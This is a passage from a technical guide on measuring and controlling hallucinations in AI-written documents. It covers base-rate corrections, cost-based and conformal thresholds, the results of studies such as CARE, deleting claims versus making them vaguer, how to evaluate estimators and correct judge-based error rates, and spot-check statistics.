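For this detector, a flag multiplies the odds by 8. At a 5% base rate they go from 1:19 to 8:19, or 30%.

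The same calculation gives a more realistic picture of HALT-RAG. Its published precision, recall and accuracy imply that half of the test items were hallucinated, which is far more than most users would see. If only 5% were hallucinated and the detector's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, its flags would mean this:

| Task | Flags that are right, 50% hallucinated | Flags that are right, 5% hallucinated (calculated) |
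|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions | 98% | 76% |
| Summaries | 71% | 12% |
| Dialogue | 71% | 11% |

Goswami and Kurra also let the detector abstain on roughly the least certain tenth of items, which raised its precision on summaries from 71% to 80%. The 80% figure also comes from a test in which half of the items were hallucinated.

Calibrated probabilities need the same adjustment when the base rate changes. A hallucination probability of 0.71, calibrated on a set where half the documents contained hallucinations, becomes about 0.11 when the true rate is 5%. A team can estimate its own base rate by checking a random sample of documents, or from the share that the detector flags. If the example detector flags 13.5% of documents, about $(0.135-0.10)/(0.80-0.10)=5\%$ of them are bad. Both adjustments assume that sensitivity and specificity stay the same on the new documents. If the new errors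 are subtler than those in the calibration set, the team has to label new documents and fit again.

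## Setting thresholds and deciding what to do with the document

A team with a document's scores can release the document unchanged, flag passages for a person to check, delete or soften the weak claims, or withhold the whole document. All of these decisions depend on a threshold. The team can calculate one if it knows how much harm errors do and how much work checks take. Otherwise, it can choose an error rate it is willing to accept and use labelled documents to find the threshold that achieves it.

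### A threshold from costs

Let $r$ be the cost of checking a claim and $c$ the cost of an error that reaches the reader. If the claim has support probability $p$, leaving it unchecked costs $(1-p)c$ on average. Checking is worthwhile when this exceeds $r$, so an editor should check every claim with

$$p<1-\frac{r}{c}.$$

HalluHard's annotators needed about five minutes per claim, which costs 5 dollars at 60 dollars an hour. If an error costs 200 dollars to fix after publication, the editor should check every claim whose probability of being correct is below 0.975. For a wrong page number that costs 10 dollars, the threshold falls to 0.5. For a wrong drug dose that could cost 100,000 dollars, it rises to 0.99995. No judge's probabilities are accurate enough to use that threshold, so the editor should check every dose.

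These are the expected costs for the three invented documents from the discussion of aggregation rules, if each error costs 200 dollars. Document A has twenty claims at 0.95, B has nineteen at 0.99 and one at 0.19, and C has ten at 0.99 and ten at 0.10.

| Expected cost in dollars | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release unread | 200 | 200 | 1,820 |
| Check every claim | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Check only claims below 0.975 | 100 | 43 | 70 |

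B takes less work to check than A because most of its risk is in one claim. The table leaves out the work of correcting errors, which makes C look easier to check than it is, since C probably has about nine errors. If correcting them would take more work than writing the document again, it makes sense to withhold C.

The table also assumes that reviewers catch every error. If they catch only a share $q$, the threshold becomes $1-r/(qc)$. With $q=0.5$, it falls from 0.975 to 0.95, because a check that misses half the errors is worth doing less often.

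The same reasoning shows when a binary detector is worth using. In an earlier example, a judge flagged 41 of a report's 300 claims. Of the flagged claims, 10 were unsupported, as were 5 of the 259 it passed, so a flagged claim had a 24% chance of being unsupported and an unflagged one a 2% chance. The flags help only if $r/c$ is between those two figures. If it is below 2%, the editor should check every claim, and if it is above 24%, the editor should check none.

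Few teams know $c$ with any precision. A threshold such as 0.975 also requires probabilities that are accurate close to 1, and achieving that accuracy takes thousands of labelled claims. Conformal risk control avoids both problems.

### Conformal risk control, step by step

Conformal risk control finds a score threshold that keeps the expected rate of a chosen error below a target, and the scores don't have to be probabilities. The version below comes from *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for checking medical summaries. CARE flags a sentence if its support score is at or below a threshold $\lambda$. A document counts as a failure if it contains at least one hallucinated sentence that CARE didn't flag.

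Suppose a team has 100 calibration documents and wants at most 15% of documents to fail.

1. People label every sentence in the 100 documents as supported or hallucinated.
2. The judge gives every sentence a support score.
3. For each document with a hallucination, the team notes the highest score that any of its hallucinated sentences received. The threshold has to reach this score for the document to pass.
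4. The team sorts these scores and sets $\lambda$ to the 15th highest, say 0.70. The 14 documents with higher values fail, and the rest pass.
5. In new documents, the system flags every sentence that scores 0.70 or less.

The limit is 14 failures because the rule chooses the lowest $\lambda$ for which

$$\frac{F(\lambda)+1}{n+1}\leq\alpha,$$

where $F(\lambda)$ is the number of calibration documents that fail, $n$ is the total number and $\alpha$ is the target. Fourteen failures give $15/101=14.9\%$, and fifteen would give 15.8%.

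The added 1 stands for the new document, which the formula treats as a failure because nobody has labelled it yet. If the new document is like the others, its own highest-scoring hallucination is equally likely to take any rank among the 101. It fails only if it ranks in the top 15, which has a probability of 15/101. (This assumes that no two documents tie.)

If 14 or fewer of the calibration documents contain a hallucination, the rule can meet the target without flagging any documents. The added 1 also sets a minimum size for the calibration set. Even with no failures, a 15% target needs at least 6 documents, a 5% target needs 19 and a 1% target needs 99.

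The method works only if a safer threshold can never increase the loss. CARE's loss meets this condition because flagging more sentences can't create an unflagged hallucination. But the share of false claims left after deleting weak ones can rise as more claims are deleted. If a document has ten claims and two are false, deleting one true claim raises the false share from 20% to 22%. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to such losses by starting at the safest threshold and stopping before the first one whose loss exceeds the target. Its guarantee requires extra assumptions about how smoothly the loss changes. In medical question answering, the extended method controlled the false share and kept more true claims than existing methods.

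### What the guarantee covers

In this example, the method guarantees that, on average, at most 15% of new documents will contain an unflagged hallucination. The guarantee holds even if the judge is poor and, unlike multiplying claim probabilities, doesn't require errors to be independent. It does require the new documents and the calibration documents to be as if drawn at random from the same pool.

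The average also covers all the calibration sets the team might have drawn. The team draws only one, and with 100 documents the true failure rate of its threshold typically differs from 15% by about 3.5 percentage points, so a rate of 18% wouldn't be unusual. To be 95% confident that its threshold keeps the rate below 15%, the team would have to allow at most 8 failures instead of 14.

The guarantee also does not apply to any particular document. The 15% is the same for a summary with ten flags as for one with none, although their risks probably differ.

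As with calibrated scores, a subgroup's failure rate can be much higher than the average. Suppose the 100 calibration documents are 80 memos and 20 reports. If all 14 failures are reports, the threshold meets the target overall but fails on 70% of reports. Calibrating on reports separately would again fix this.

The guarantee no longer holds when new documents differ from those used for calibration. On private hospital records, Bedi and colleagues got a failure rate of 12.7% when they split the documents at random, but 17.5% when they calibrated on short documents and tested on long ones. On the other four collections, the rate stayed below 15% even with this change. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) reports that existing conformal filters were not robust when the data changed or when the evidence contained distracting passages.

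Length also makes the 15% target harder to meet for research reports. If a document has one hallucinated sentence, the system has to catch it 85% of the time. If it has fifteen, and the misses are independent, the system has to catch each one 98.9% of the time, which usually requires flagging much of the text.

Defining failure less strictly helps. *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (Kuwahara, Lin and colleagues, 2025) applies conformal methods to omissions, and accepts a summary if it keeps at least a chosen share of the important sentences. For hallucinations, a report could similarly be accepted if the system flags at least, say, 90% of its hallucinated sentences. This guarantee is weaker, but a system could meet it for a 300-claim report without flagging most of the report.

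### CARE on five kinds of medical text

Bedi and colleagues tested CARE on about 500 documents from each of four collections and 123 from a fifth, ACI-Bench. Llama 3.3 70B wrote the summaries. GPT-5 labelled each summary sentence as supported or not, and a cheaper model, GPT-5 mini, acted as the judge. It rated every sentence five times, with 1 for supported, 0.5 for partly supported and 0 for unsupported, and the average was the support score. The researchers calibrated on a random 70% of the documents, tested on the rest, and repeated this 100 times. These are the results for a 15% target, with the last column calculated from the paper's other figures:

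| Source text | Summaries with an unflagged hallucination | Sentences flagged | Hallucinated sentences caught | Flags that were right (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor–patient conversations (ACI-Bench) | 12.2% | 13.7% | 87.5% | 28% |
| Hospital stays (MIMIC-BHC) | 12.5% | 13.5% | 85.7% | 39% |
| Chest X-ray reports (MIMIC-CXR) | 5.7% | 24.4% | 82.9% | 22% |
| Private discharge records (Priv-DS) | 12.8% | 22.6% | 94.9% | 36% |
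| Biomedical papers (SumPubMed) | 6.8% | 7.7% | 86.2% | 49% |

CARE met the target on all five collections. It flagged 8 to 24% of sentences and caught 83 to 95% of the hallucinated ones. In one summary of a heart patient's visit, it flagged 6 of 33 sentences, including both sentences that GPT-5 had labelled as hallucinated. The other four were false alarms about the treatment plan.

The failure rates for the X-ray reports and the papers were far below 15%, which suggests that CARE flagged more than it needed to. This is probably because the average of five ratings moves in steps of 0.1 and many sentences share the same score. Lowering the threshold by one step could then let through enough hallucinations to raise the failure rate from 6% to above 15%.

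Without calibration, a threshold of 0.5 missed the target in 5 of 7 combinations of judge and collection, but the misses were fairly small, with failure rates of 15.8 to 19.6%. A threshold of 0.5 can also be too cautious. On X-ray reports, an entailment model met the target by flagging 58% of sentences, and calibration cut this to 40%. Choosing the threshold with the best F1 was much riskier. For hallucinations, it missed the target in 9 of 15 combinations, and with AlignScore as the judge, 71% of the discharge summaries had an unflagged hallucination.

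Calibration controls the failure rate but can't make a weak judge useful. To meet the target, the entailment model had to flag 40 to 74% of sentences, and a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, had to flag every sentence in both collections where the researchers tried it. The share flagged also depends on which model wrote the summaries. CARE had to flag 37 to 62% of sentences when Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 or GPT-5 mini wrote them, so the 8 to 24% for Llama's summaries shouldn't be taken as typical of other models.

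CARE also looks for omissions by marking source sentences that seem both important and missing from the summary. This takes two thresholds, and the researchers show that they must be calibrated together. When they calibrated the importance threshold alone and then added a filter for content the summary already covered, the average share of omissions missed rose to between 19% and 50%, above the target on every collection. A team that calibrates a hallucination threshold and then hides the flags on sentences it considers unimportant could likewise miss more hallucinations than its target allows.

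The guarantee is relative to GPT-5's labels, so it is only as reliable as those labels. In 46 documents that clinicians had labelled, CARE flagged 88% of the sentences they had marked as hallucinated.

### Flagging or withholding

Bedi and colleagues used the same calibration method to decide whether to withhold whole summaries. They scored each summary by either the minimum or the mean of its sentence scores, and the system withheld the summary if that score was too low. They counted a released summary as a failure if it contained a hallucination.

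Both rules are as valid as flagging, but they rejected 28 to 84% of summaries, including many without a hallucination. Depending on the collection, the minimum rule rejected 6 to 73% of the summaries without a hallucination, and the mean rule rejected 10 to 44%. The last two columns below are calculated from the published rejection and failure rates.

| Source text | Rejected, minimum | Rejected, mean | Released summaries with a hallucination, minimum | Released summaries with a hallucination, mean |
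|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 83.6% | 59.3% | 35% | 39% |
| Hospital stays | 78.8% | 56.8% | 14% | 35% |
| X-ray reports | 68.1% | 28.7% | 8% | 21% |
| Discharge records | 81.2% | 78.5% | 65% | 68% |
| Papers | 28.5% | 27.5% | 16% | 20% |

The calculated figures show that hallucinations in the released summaries are a bigger problem than the number of rejections. With the mean, the system released only about a fifth of the discharge summaries, and roughly two thirds of those contained a hallucination. The average failure rate over all discharge summaries was still 14.7%, just inside the 15% target, because a withheld summary counts as a success. A hospital that expected 85% of the released summaries to be sound would find that only about a third were.

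Flagging doesn't have this problem, because every summary reaches a reader and the failure rate applies to all of them. But someone has to deal with the flags. Summaries of conversations averaged 3.7 flags each, so most would need checking. If no reviewer is available, withholding may be the only safe choice. Withholding is also reasonable when a replacement is easy to get, such as the original X-ray report in place of its summary.

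A flag also helps only if the reviewer acts on it. In a small study, three clinicians reviewed 75 summaries, about half of them with CARE's flags. They removed or rewrote 56% of the hallucinated sentences with CARE and 47% without it. But in the summaries with flags, they corrected 51% of the flagged hallucinations and 58% of the unflagged ones, so the flags probably didn't cause the improvement. The study used an earlier version of the system and is too small to settle the question. A team that relies on flagging should measure how many errors remain after review, since the guarantee covers only what the system flags.

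### Deleting weak claims

Deletion needs no reviewer. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, split a response into claims, score them, delete those that score too low and merge the rest into a new response. For each calibration response, they find the lowest threshold that leaves only correct claims at that level and at every stricter one. They then sort these thresholds and choose the one in position

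$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil .$$

With 100 responses and a 15% target, this is the 86th lowest, which is also the 15th highest. The calculation is the same as in the CARE example, but here the system deletes the weak claims instead of flagging them.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4. It raised the share of fully correct responses from 30% to 80% on biographies, from 78% to 93% on Natural Questions (a set of real search queries), and from 75% to 95% on mathematics problems. The filtered responses kept most of the original claims.

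Later tests were less encouraging. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, applied the filter to answers based on up to three rounds of searching, where each search could use what the previous one had found. With a 95% target, 96 to 97% of filtered answers were fully supported, compared with 56 to 76% before filtering. But an answer with no claims left counts as fully supported, and between 49% and 90% of the answers were empty. The results for GPT-4o mini show how much this matters:

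| Questions and target | Answers with any claims left | Claims kept | Non-empty answers fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, 80% | 64.6% | 44.7% | 70.3% |
| Natural Questions, 95% | 9.7% | 4.4% | 71.7% |
| TriviaQA, 80% | 92.6% | 81.4% | 80.7% |
| TriviaQA, 95% | 48.4% | 31.1% | 95.1% |

On Natural Questions, raising the target from 80% to 95% made the remaining answers hardly any more reliable. Nearly all the improvement came from deleting whole answers. On TriviaQA, the same change made the remaining answers much more reliable.

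The filter did poorly partly because of how it scored claims. It multiplied the similarity between the question and a passage by the similarity between the passage and the claim, then took the highest result. Similarity is a weak sign of support. For example, the false claim that Marie Curie shared the 1903 physics prize with Ernest Rutherford is very similar to a passage listing the real winners. An entailment model would probably do better. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* reports that small entailment-based verifiers consistently beat large models' confidence ratings while using a fraction of the compute.

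The calibration sets were also very small. With 30 questions and a 95% target, the formula picks the highest of the 30 thresholds, so one false claim with a high score can make the filter delete nearly everything.

Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, repeated the test with GPT-6 Luna, a newer model that decided whether to search again. On Natural Questions with a 95% target, 89% of the non-empty answers were fully supported, up from 65% without filtering. Only 17% of the answers had any claims left, so the newer model didn't solve the problem, but the test used the same scoring method and calibration set size as before.

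### Thresholds that adapt to the prompt

A single threshold can be too strict for some subjects and too lenient for others. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues, 2026) filtered long answers about eight kinds of subject, aiming for 80% of the filtered answers to be fully correct. For Gemma 3 12B, using one threshold for all eight made 88% of the answers about films fully correct, but only 65% of those about artworks. On average, a category's rate differed from the target by 6.5 percentage points.

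Their solution uses two calibration sets. They train a small neural network on one set to predict from a prompt's wording how strict the threshold needs to be. They divide each claim's uncertainty score by this prediction, which makes scores from easy and hard prompts comparable, and calibrate a single threshold on the other set. The overall guarantee still holds even if the network predicts badly. The average gap fell to 0.9 points without anyone telling the system which category a prompt belonged to.

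The adaptive method changes which claims it deletes but doesn't delete many fewer. For both Mistral 7B and Gemma, it deleted between 79% and 92% of claims, depending on the category, and left an average of four or five per answer. With Mistral, it deleted 82% of the correct claims. An older method that enforces the target for each listed category deleted more of Gemma's claims, about 89% on average compared with 82% for the adaptive method.

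### What deletion loses

Counting the deleted claims understates the damage when claims depend on one another. Suppose a report states that a trial had 40 patients, that 30 of them improved and that the drug therefore worked for 75%. If the filter deletes the number of patients, the conclusion is still true, but the reader can no longer see where it comes from. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (Mo, Tan and Zhang, 2026) describes earlier work that graphs which claims follow from which, so that the filter keeps a claim only if it also keeps the steps that lead to it. This method suits arguments and calculations better than biographies, where most facts stand alone.

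Deleting a qualification can be worse than breaking an argument. Suppose a summary says that a drug lowered blood pressure, and the next sentence says that the effect disappeared after six months. If the search finds evidence only for the first claim, the filter will delete the second. Every remaining claim has support, but the summary is misleading, and readers can't notice because nothing shows that a sentence is missing. A system that deletes claims should at least mark each deletion and let readers see what was removed.

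### Making a claim vaguer

A model may have low confidence in one detail of a claim but high confidence in the rest. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) therefore replaces doubtful claims with vaguer ones, a method it calls selective abstraction. The model splits its response into claims and rates its confidence in each. For every claim below the threshold, it writes increasingly vague versions and rates those too. The system keeps the most specific version that passes, or deletes the claim if none does. The model then rewrites the resulting claims as ordinary text.

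For example, Amelia Earhart's date of birth could be made less specific, from 24 July 1897 to July 1897, then 1897, then the late nineteenth century. In 2023, Google's chatbot Bard embarrassed the company by wrongly claiming that the James Webb Space Telescope took the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. The vaguer claim that the telescope had taken such pictures would have been true and might have avoided the embarrassment.

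To measure how much information a claim keeps, Goren and colleagues count how many things it could describe. If $E$ is the set of all people, for example, and $E_c$ is the set of people for whom claim $c$ would be true, then

$$I(c)=1-\frac{\ln|E_c|}{\ln|E|}.$$

Wikidata, a public database, lists about 12.35 million people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore has an information score of 0.39, and "born in England" has a score of 0.28. Changing London to England keeps about 70% of the information that deleting the claim would lose.

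Goren and colleagues compared making doubtful claims vaguer with deleting them, testing five models on biographies and on questions about 38 subjects. Averaged over different levels of retained information, the share of unsupported claims was 10 to 36% lower with vaguer claims than with deletion. GPT-5.2 improved the most, from 11.6% to 7.5% on biographies. They also tested a simpler method, in which the model rewrites each doubtful claim once without producing a series. The full method beat it by only 7 to 8% on average, so most of the benefit seems to come from rewriting claims instead of deleting them.

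The threshold can again come from a calibration set. For each claim, the researchers find the lowest confidence threshold at which the system would choose a correct version, then take a quantile of those thresholds. This controls the share of claims that are wrong, which suits long texts better than controlling the share of documents with any error. In their tests, the actual share of wrong claims was usually close to the target but varied somewhat because the calibration sets were small.

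The method relies on the model's stated confidence, so it leaves in errors stated with high confidence. Human and AI judges still generally preferred the vaguer responses to the originals, though the strength of this preference varied between models.

Whether a vaguer claim is useful depends on what the reader needs it for. A biography can give only the year of someone's birth and still be good, but a paracetamol leaflet that includes no figure for the maximum daily dose is useless to a patient. If a doubtful detail is what people will read the document for, someone has to check it before the document is released.

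## Testing an estimator and comparing it with alternatives

Before a team uses an estimator to decide which documents to release, it should test the estimator on documents that people have already checked. Published results are a poor substitute. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) tested 46 confidence scores on four tasks with three small models. For a given model, the better of two scores on one task was also better on another task only about 55% of the time. The ranking changed less when they kept the task and changed the model, so a team should above all test on its own kind of document.

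### A fair test

In a fair comparison, claim scoring and a binary detector use the same documents, evidence and underlying model. Otherwise, one method may do better only because it used a better search tool or a newer model. Claim scoring also uses many more model calls, so it makes sense to run the detector several times on each document.

The test needs labels for claims as well as for whole documents. A document label can show whether a flag was right, but not whether an estimate of eight errors was close. Oukelmoun and colleagues' system gives a verdict on every claim, but they couldn't measure how accurate those verdicts were because their test collections had matching labels only for whole responses. Annotators should also read the full document, because a list of extracted claims leaves out whatever the extractor missed.

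Some test documents should have no unsupported claims, some a few and some many, in roughly the proportions the team expects. A test with only clean and very bad documents makes every method look good. Suppose estimator A's figure for the unsupported fraction is typically off by 5 percentage points and estimator B's by 10. If their errors follow a normal distribution, their AUROCs depend heavily on which documents the test includes:

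| Test documents | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean and 30% unsupported | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Clean and 5% unsupported | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Clean and 2% unsupported | 0.61 | 0.56 |

Correlations rise in the same way. If half the documents are clean and half are 30% unsupported, A's estimates have a correlation of 0.95 with the true fractions. If the true fractions are spread evenly between 0 and 10%, the correlation is only 0.50.

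Artificial errors can also be recognizable from their wording. *PARALLAX* (2026) describes a detector that did worse on two benchmarks, HaluEval and MedHallu, than a baseline that used only the text's surface features. The paper therefore applies three checks to any AUROC above 0.85. The lower end of its 95% interval should be at least 0.80, shuffling the labels should bring the AUROC down to about chance, and the method should beat the text-only baseline by at least 0.05. HALT-RAG's low calibration errors deserve extra caution because they come from HaluEval.

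As with calibration, all claims from one document belong in the same split. So do all answers to one request, because they share a source. Margins of error should come from resampling whole documents, because claims from the same document are not independent tests.

### Length as a baseline

Every comparison should include a method that uses only length. In RAGTruth, 27% of the shortest fifth of Llama 2 13B's answers contain a hallucination, compared with 85% of the longest fifth. Agnimo and colleagues found that the number of tokens predicted hallucinations in these answers with an AUROC of 0.75, while the best of the 46 confidence scores reached 0.69. *HalluCXR* (2026) reports a similar result for AI-written answers about chest X-rays. A model based on length alone had an AUROC of 0.843, and adding the stated confidence, the type of question and the type of case raised it only to 0.858.

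This isn't surprising when the label is "contains any hallucination", but length can't help an editor choose between two reports that both have 300 claims. Among RAGTruth answers of similar length, the token count had an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.57. A good test therefore also reports results separately for each range of lengths.

Length can also distort the labels. If an automatic grader scores long answers too harshly, and a confidence score falls as answers get longer, the confidence score will match the labels more often than it should. This raises its AUROC without making it any better at finding errors. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) shows that any bias shared by the score and the labels can have this effect. Using human labels may remove the effect, but adding more test documents won't.

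### Which measure answers which question

| Question | Measure |
|---|---|
| Does the worse document usually get the worse score? | AUROC |
| How much of each document is unsupported? | Correlation and average error in percentage points |
| How many bad documents get through if we release only the safest? | Error rate against the share of documents released |
| Can we take the stated probability literally? | Calibration error and Brier score |

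AUROC doesn't depend on how common bad documents are, so it is easier to compare across collections. But when bad documents are rare, it can be high despite many false alarms. The area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC) reflects those false alarms better. It averages the share of flagged documents that are bad as the threshold loosens, and a useless score gets an AUPRC equal to the share of bad documents in the collection. An AUPRC of 0.5 is therefore no better than chance if half the documents are bad, but very good if only 2% are.

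Correlation doesn't measure how far estimates are from the true values. An estimator that always reports twice the true unsupported fraction has a correlation of 1, so evaluations need to report the average error as well.

For selective release, the most useful result is a curve. Suppose 20 of 100 documents contain a serious error. A team that releases 50 at random will release about 10 bad ones, an error rate of 20%. If the 50 documents with the best scores include 4 bad ones, the rate is 8%. A perfect score would bring it to 0, so this one achieves 60% of the possible improvement. The prediction–rejection ratio (PRR) makes the same comparison across all possible shares:

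$$\text{PRR}=\frac{A_{\text{score}}-A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{perfect}}-A_{\text{random}}},$$

where $A$ is the area under the curve of average quality against the share of documents kept. PRR is a convenient summary, but a team that always releases about half its documents should look at that point on the curve.

Both approaches must also score the same unit. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, the best AUROC for claims ranged from 0.67 to 0.80, while no method exceeded 0.72 for sentences. These figures don't measure how well a method ranks whole documents.

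### Errors in the labels

Checking claims by hand is slow, so many tests use a language model's verdicts as labels. People agreed with the grader behind OpenAI's August 2025 error rates on only 75% of claims. When OpenAI examined the disagreements, it found that the grader tended to identify more real errors than the people did. This is somewhat reassuring, but a review of disagreements doesn't cover claims that both the grader and the people got wrong.

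The 75% agreement rate is also hard to reconcile with the published results, where the grader marked between 4.5% and 12.9% of claims as wrong. If the checked claims were a random sample, the grader could have marked at most about 13% of them as wrong when people didn't. The rest of the disagreements, at least 12% of the claims, would be ones that people marked as wrong and the grader passed, which doesn't fit well with OpenAI's account of the disagreements. The sample probably contained more flagged claims than usual, in which case 75% isn't a good guide to the grader's accuracy on ordinary claims.

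Human labels can also expose faults in the software around a grader. In *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (Cochran, 2026), two people labeled 100 claims with citations. They agreed with each other on 94, but the automatic scorer agreed with them on only 50 to 54. The scorer had been reading only the first 1,500 characters of the evidence cited by one of the two systems being compared. Fixing this raised its agreement to between 65 and 69 claims, still below the standard Cochran had set in advance.

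### Half the flags were wrong in a cardiology study

Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, carried out an unusually thorough audit of a claim checker. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions about European heart guidelines from memory. GPT-4.1 mini then split the answers into claims and compared each general medical claim with five guideline passages. The researchers ran this three times with each of four search set-ups and reviewed all 606 claims the checker initially marked as contradicted. A physician confirmed the true hallucinations.

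| What the review found | Flagged claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The claim contradicts the guideline | 284 | 47% |
| The claim agrees with the guideline | 235 | 39% |
| Another source supports the claim, and the guideline doesn't contradict it | 50 | 8% |
| The claim follows a different version of the guideline | 37 | 6% |

Depending on the search set-up, between 44.7% and 50.6% of the flags were true hallucinations. If a hallucination is any claim that the chosen evidence doesn't support, the last two rows also count, and 61% of the flags were correct. But the 606 flags covered only 160 distinct claims, of which 59 (37%) contradicted the guideline.

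The checker also missed errors. The physician reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing any verdicts and found 5 wrong. The sample was chosen to include 11 claims that a second checker had disputed, and 3 of the 5 errors were among them. After adjusting for this, Masimov and colleagues estimate that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong, with a 95% interval of 0.7% to 6.7%. That is about 450 errors among all 14,274 accepted claims, more than the 284 the checker caught.

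These mistakes nearly cancel out in the overall rate. The checker flagged 4.1% of the claims it reached a verdict on, and the audit implies that about 4.9% were wrong (range 2.5% to 8.4%). That difference could be acceptable to someone comparing models, but an editor working from the flags would waste half their effort on correct claims and probably miss most of the errors.

The system also rewrote flagged claims, and the paper reports that 1.7% of final answers contained a genuine error. However, this figure counts only errors in claims that the checker was still flagging at the end. It leaves out about 450 errors that the checker had accepted, nearly one for every four answers. Rewriting had introduced 17 of the 49 errors that the figure does include.

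Three runs of the checker together flagged about twice as many of the 59 known hallucinations as a single run did (71 to 80%, compared with 36 to 41%). A comparison based on one run of each method could therefore depend heavily on chance. Using a second model to separate true hallucinations from false alarms helped less. GPT-5.4 confirmed 82% of the true hallucinations, but it also repeated 48% of the first checker's false alarms, so agreement between two models can't replace human labels. The human labels are also limited, because one physician did all the clinical review.

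### How the grading set-up changes the result

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, trained Llama 3.1 8B with five methods that are supposed to make models more accurate, including a much shorter version of the training that Chen and colleagues used at Meta. They scored the long answers with VeriScore. Apart from one small gain and one misleading result from very short answers, no method was significantly better than the original model. Changes to the grading had larger effects:

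| Change in the grading | Effect |
|---|---|
| Check biographies against Wikipedia instead of web search results | Supported share falls by about 20 points |
| Ignore claims that are irrelevant to the request | Supported share falls by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 on other requests |
| Leave out answers with no claims instead of scoring them 0 | One method rises from 10% to 78% |
| Use a different model to grade short answers | Up to a third of the labels change on one set of questions |

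By comparison, the models that wrote full biographies had supported shares within 7 points of one another. Switching to Wikipedia also changed how these models ranked. The method that jumped from 10% to 78% had learned to give one-word answers, most of which contained nothing to check.

Two of the researchers then labelled 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts, and agreed on 78%. Where they agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. Its main fault in this test was rejecting claims it should have accepted, probably in part because of failed searches.

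### Correcting a measured rate

A sample checked by people can correct a rate measured by a judge. The simplest way is to measure how often each of the judge's verdicts is right. VeriScore accepted about 43% of the claims in the original Llama's biographies. In the audit, about 97% of accepted claims and 35% of rejected claims were actually supported, so the true supported share would be about $0.43\times0.97+0.57\times0.35$, or 62%. This estimate is rough because the audit combined different models and requests and left out claims on which the annotators disagreed. The same correction also won't work for documents with far fewer errors, where a larger share of the flags would be false alarms.

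The correction given earlier for counting flags adapts better to such changes. With $f$ for the share of claims flagged, $r$ for the true unsupported share, and $d$ and $\alpha$ again for the judge's catch rate and false-alarm rate, it takes the form given in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026):

$$\hat r=\frac{f-\alpha}{d-\alpha}.$$

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, also account for the uncertainty in $d$ and $\alpha$, which come from a limited number of labels. If the judge scores $N$ claims, and people have labelled $m_1$ unsupported and $m_0$ supported ones, the standard error is roughly

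$$\frac{1}{d-\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{f(1-f)}{N}+\frac{r^2d(1-d)}{m_1}+\frac{(1-r)^2\alpha(1-\alpha)}{m_0}}.$$

Suppose a judge with detection rate $d=0.67$ and false-alarm rate $\alpha=0.11$ flags 13.8% of 30,000 claims. The corrected error rate is 5%. But if $d$ and $\alpha$ are estimated from 300 randomly chosen claims, the 95% margin is about 6.6 points, so the true rate could be from 0 to nearly 12%. The 300 human labels alone would give 5% with a margin of only 2.5 points, so the team would do better to ignore the judge. When errors are rare, even a small uncertainty about the false-alarm rate widens the margin a lot, because that rate applies to almost every claim.

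A method called PPI++ combines the two sources more carefully. It starts with the unsupported share $\bar y$ in the human-labelled sample and adjusts it:

$$\hat r=\bar y+\lambda\,(f_{\text{all}}-f_{\text{sample}}).$$

If the judge flags a larger share of the sample than of all the claims, the sample probably contains too many errors, so PPI++ lowers the estimate. The weight $\lambda$ is small for a weak judge. In the example, PPI++ would reduce the margin from 2.5 to about 2.3 points. With a judge that catches 95% of unsupported claims and wrongly flags 1% of supported ones, the margin would be about 1.2 points.

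Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, warns against measuring a judge's error rates on one model's answers and using them for another's. On biology questions, one judge's $d-\alpha$ was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B. Using the same correction for two models can make the better one look worse, with an interval that seems to rule out chance. The formula also becomes unreliable when there are too few labels. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one catalogue had only three labelled examples of invented items, and three of its four corrected rates fell below zero.

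### Spot checks

An editor without a reliable judge can check a few randomly chosen claims. If a document has $n$ claims, $K$ of them unsupported, and the editor checks $b$, the probability of finding nothing wrong is

$$P(\text{clean check})=\binom{n-K}{b}\Big/\binom{n}{b}.$$

Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, use this to calculate how much a clean check should increase confidence in the whole document. If $p$ is the probability beforehand that the document has no errors, and $q$ is the probability that a bad document gets a clean check, the probability afterwards is

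$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)q}.$$

Suppose a document is equally likely to have no errors or exactly two, and the editor checks five claims:

| Claims in the document | Chance of missing both errors | Chance the document is error-free after a clean check | Clean checks needed to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 82% | 7 |
| 50 | 81% | 55% | 33 |
| 200 | 95% | 51% | 133 |

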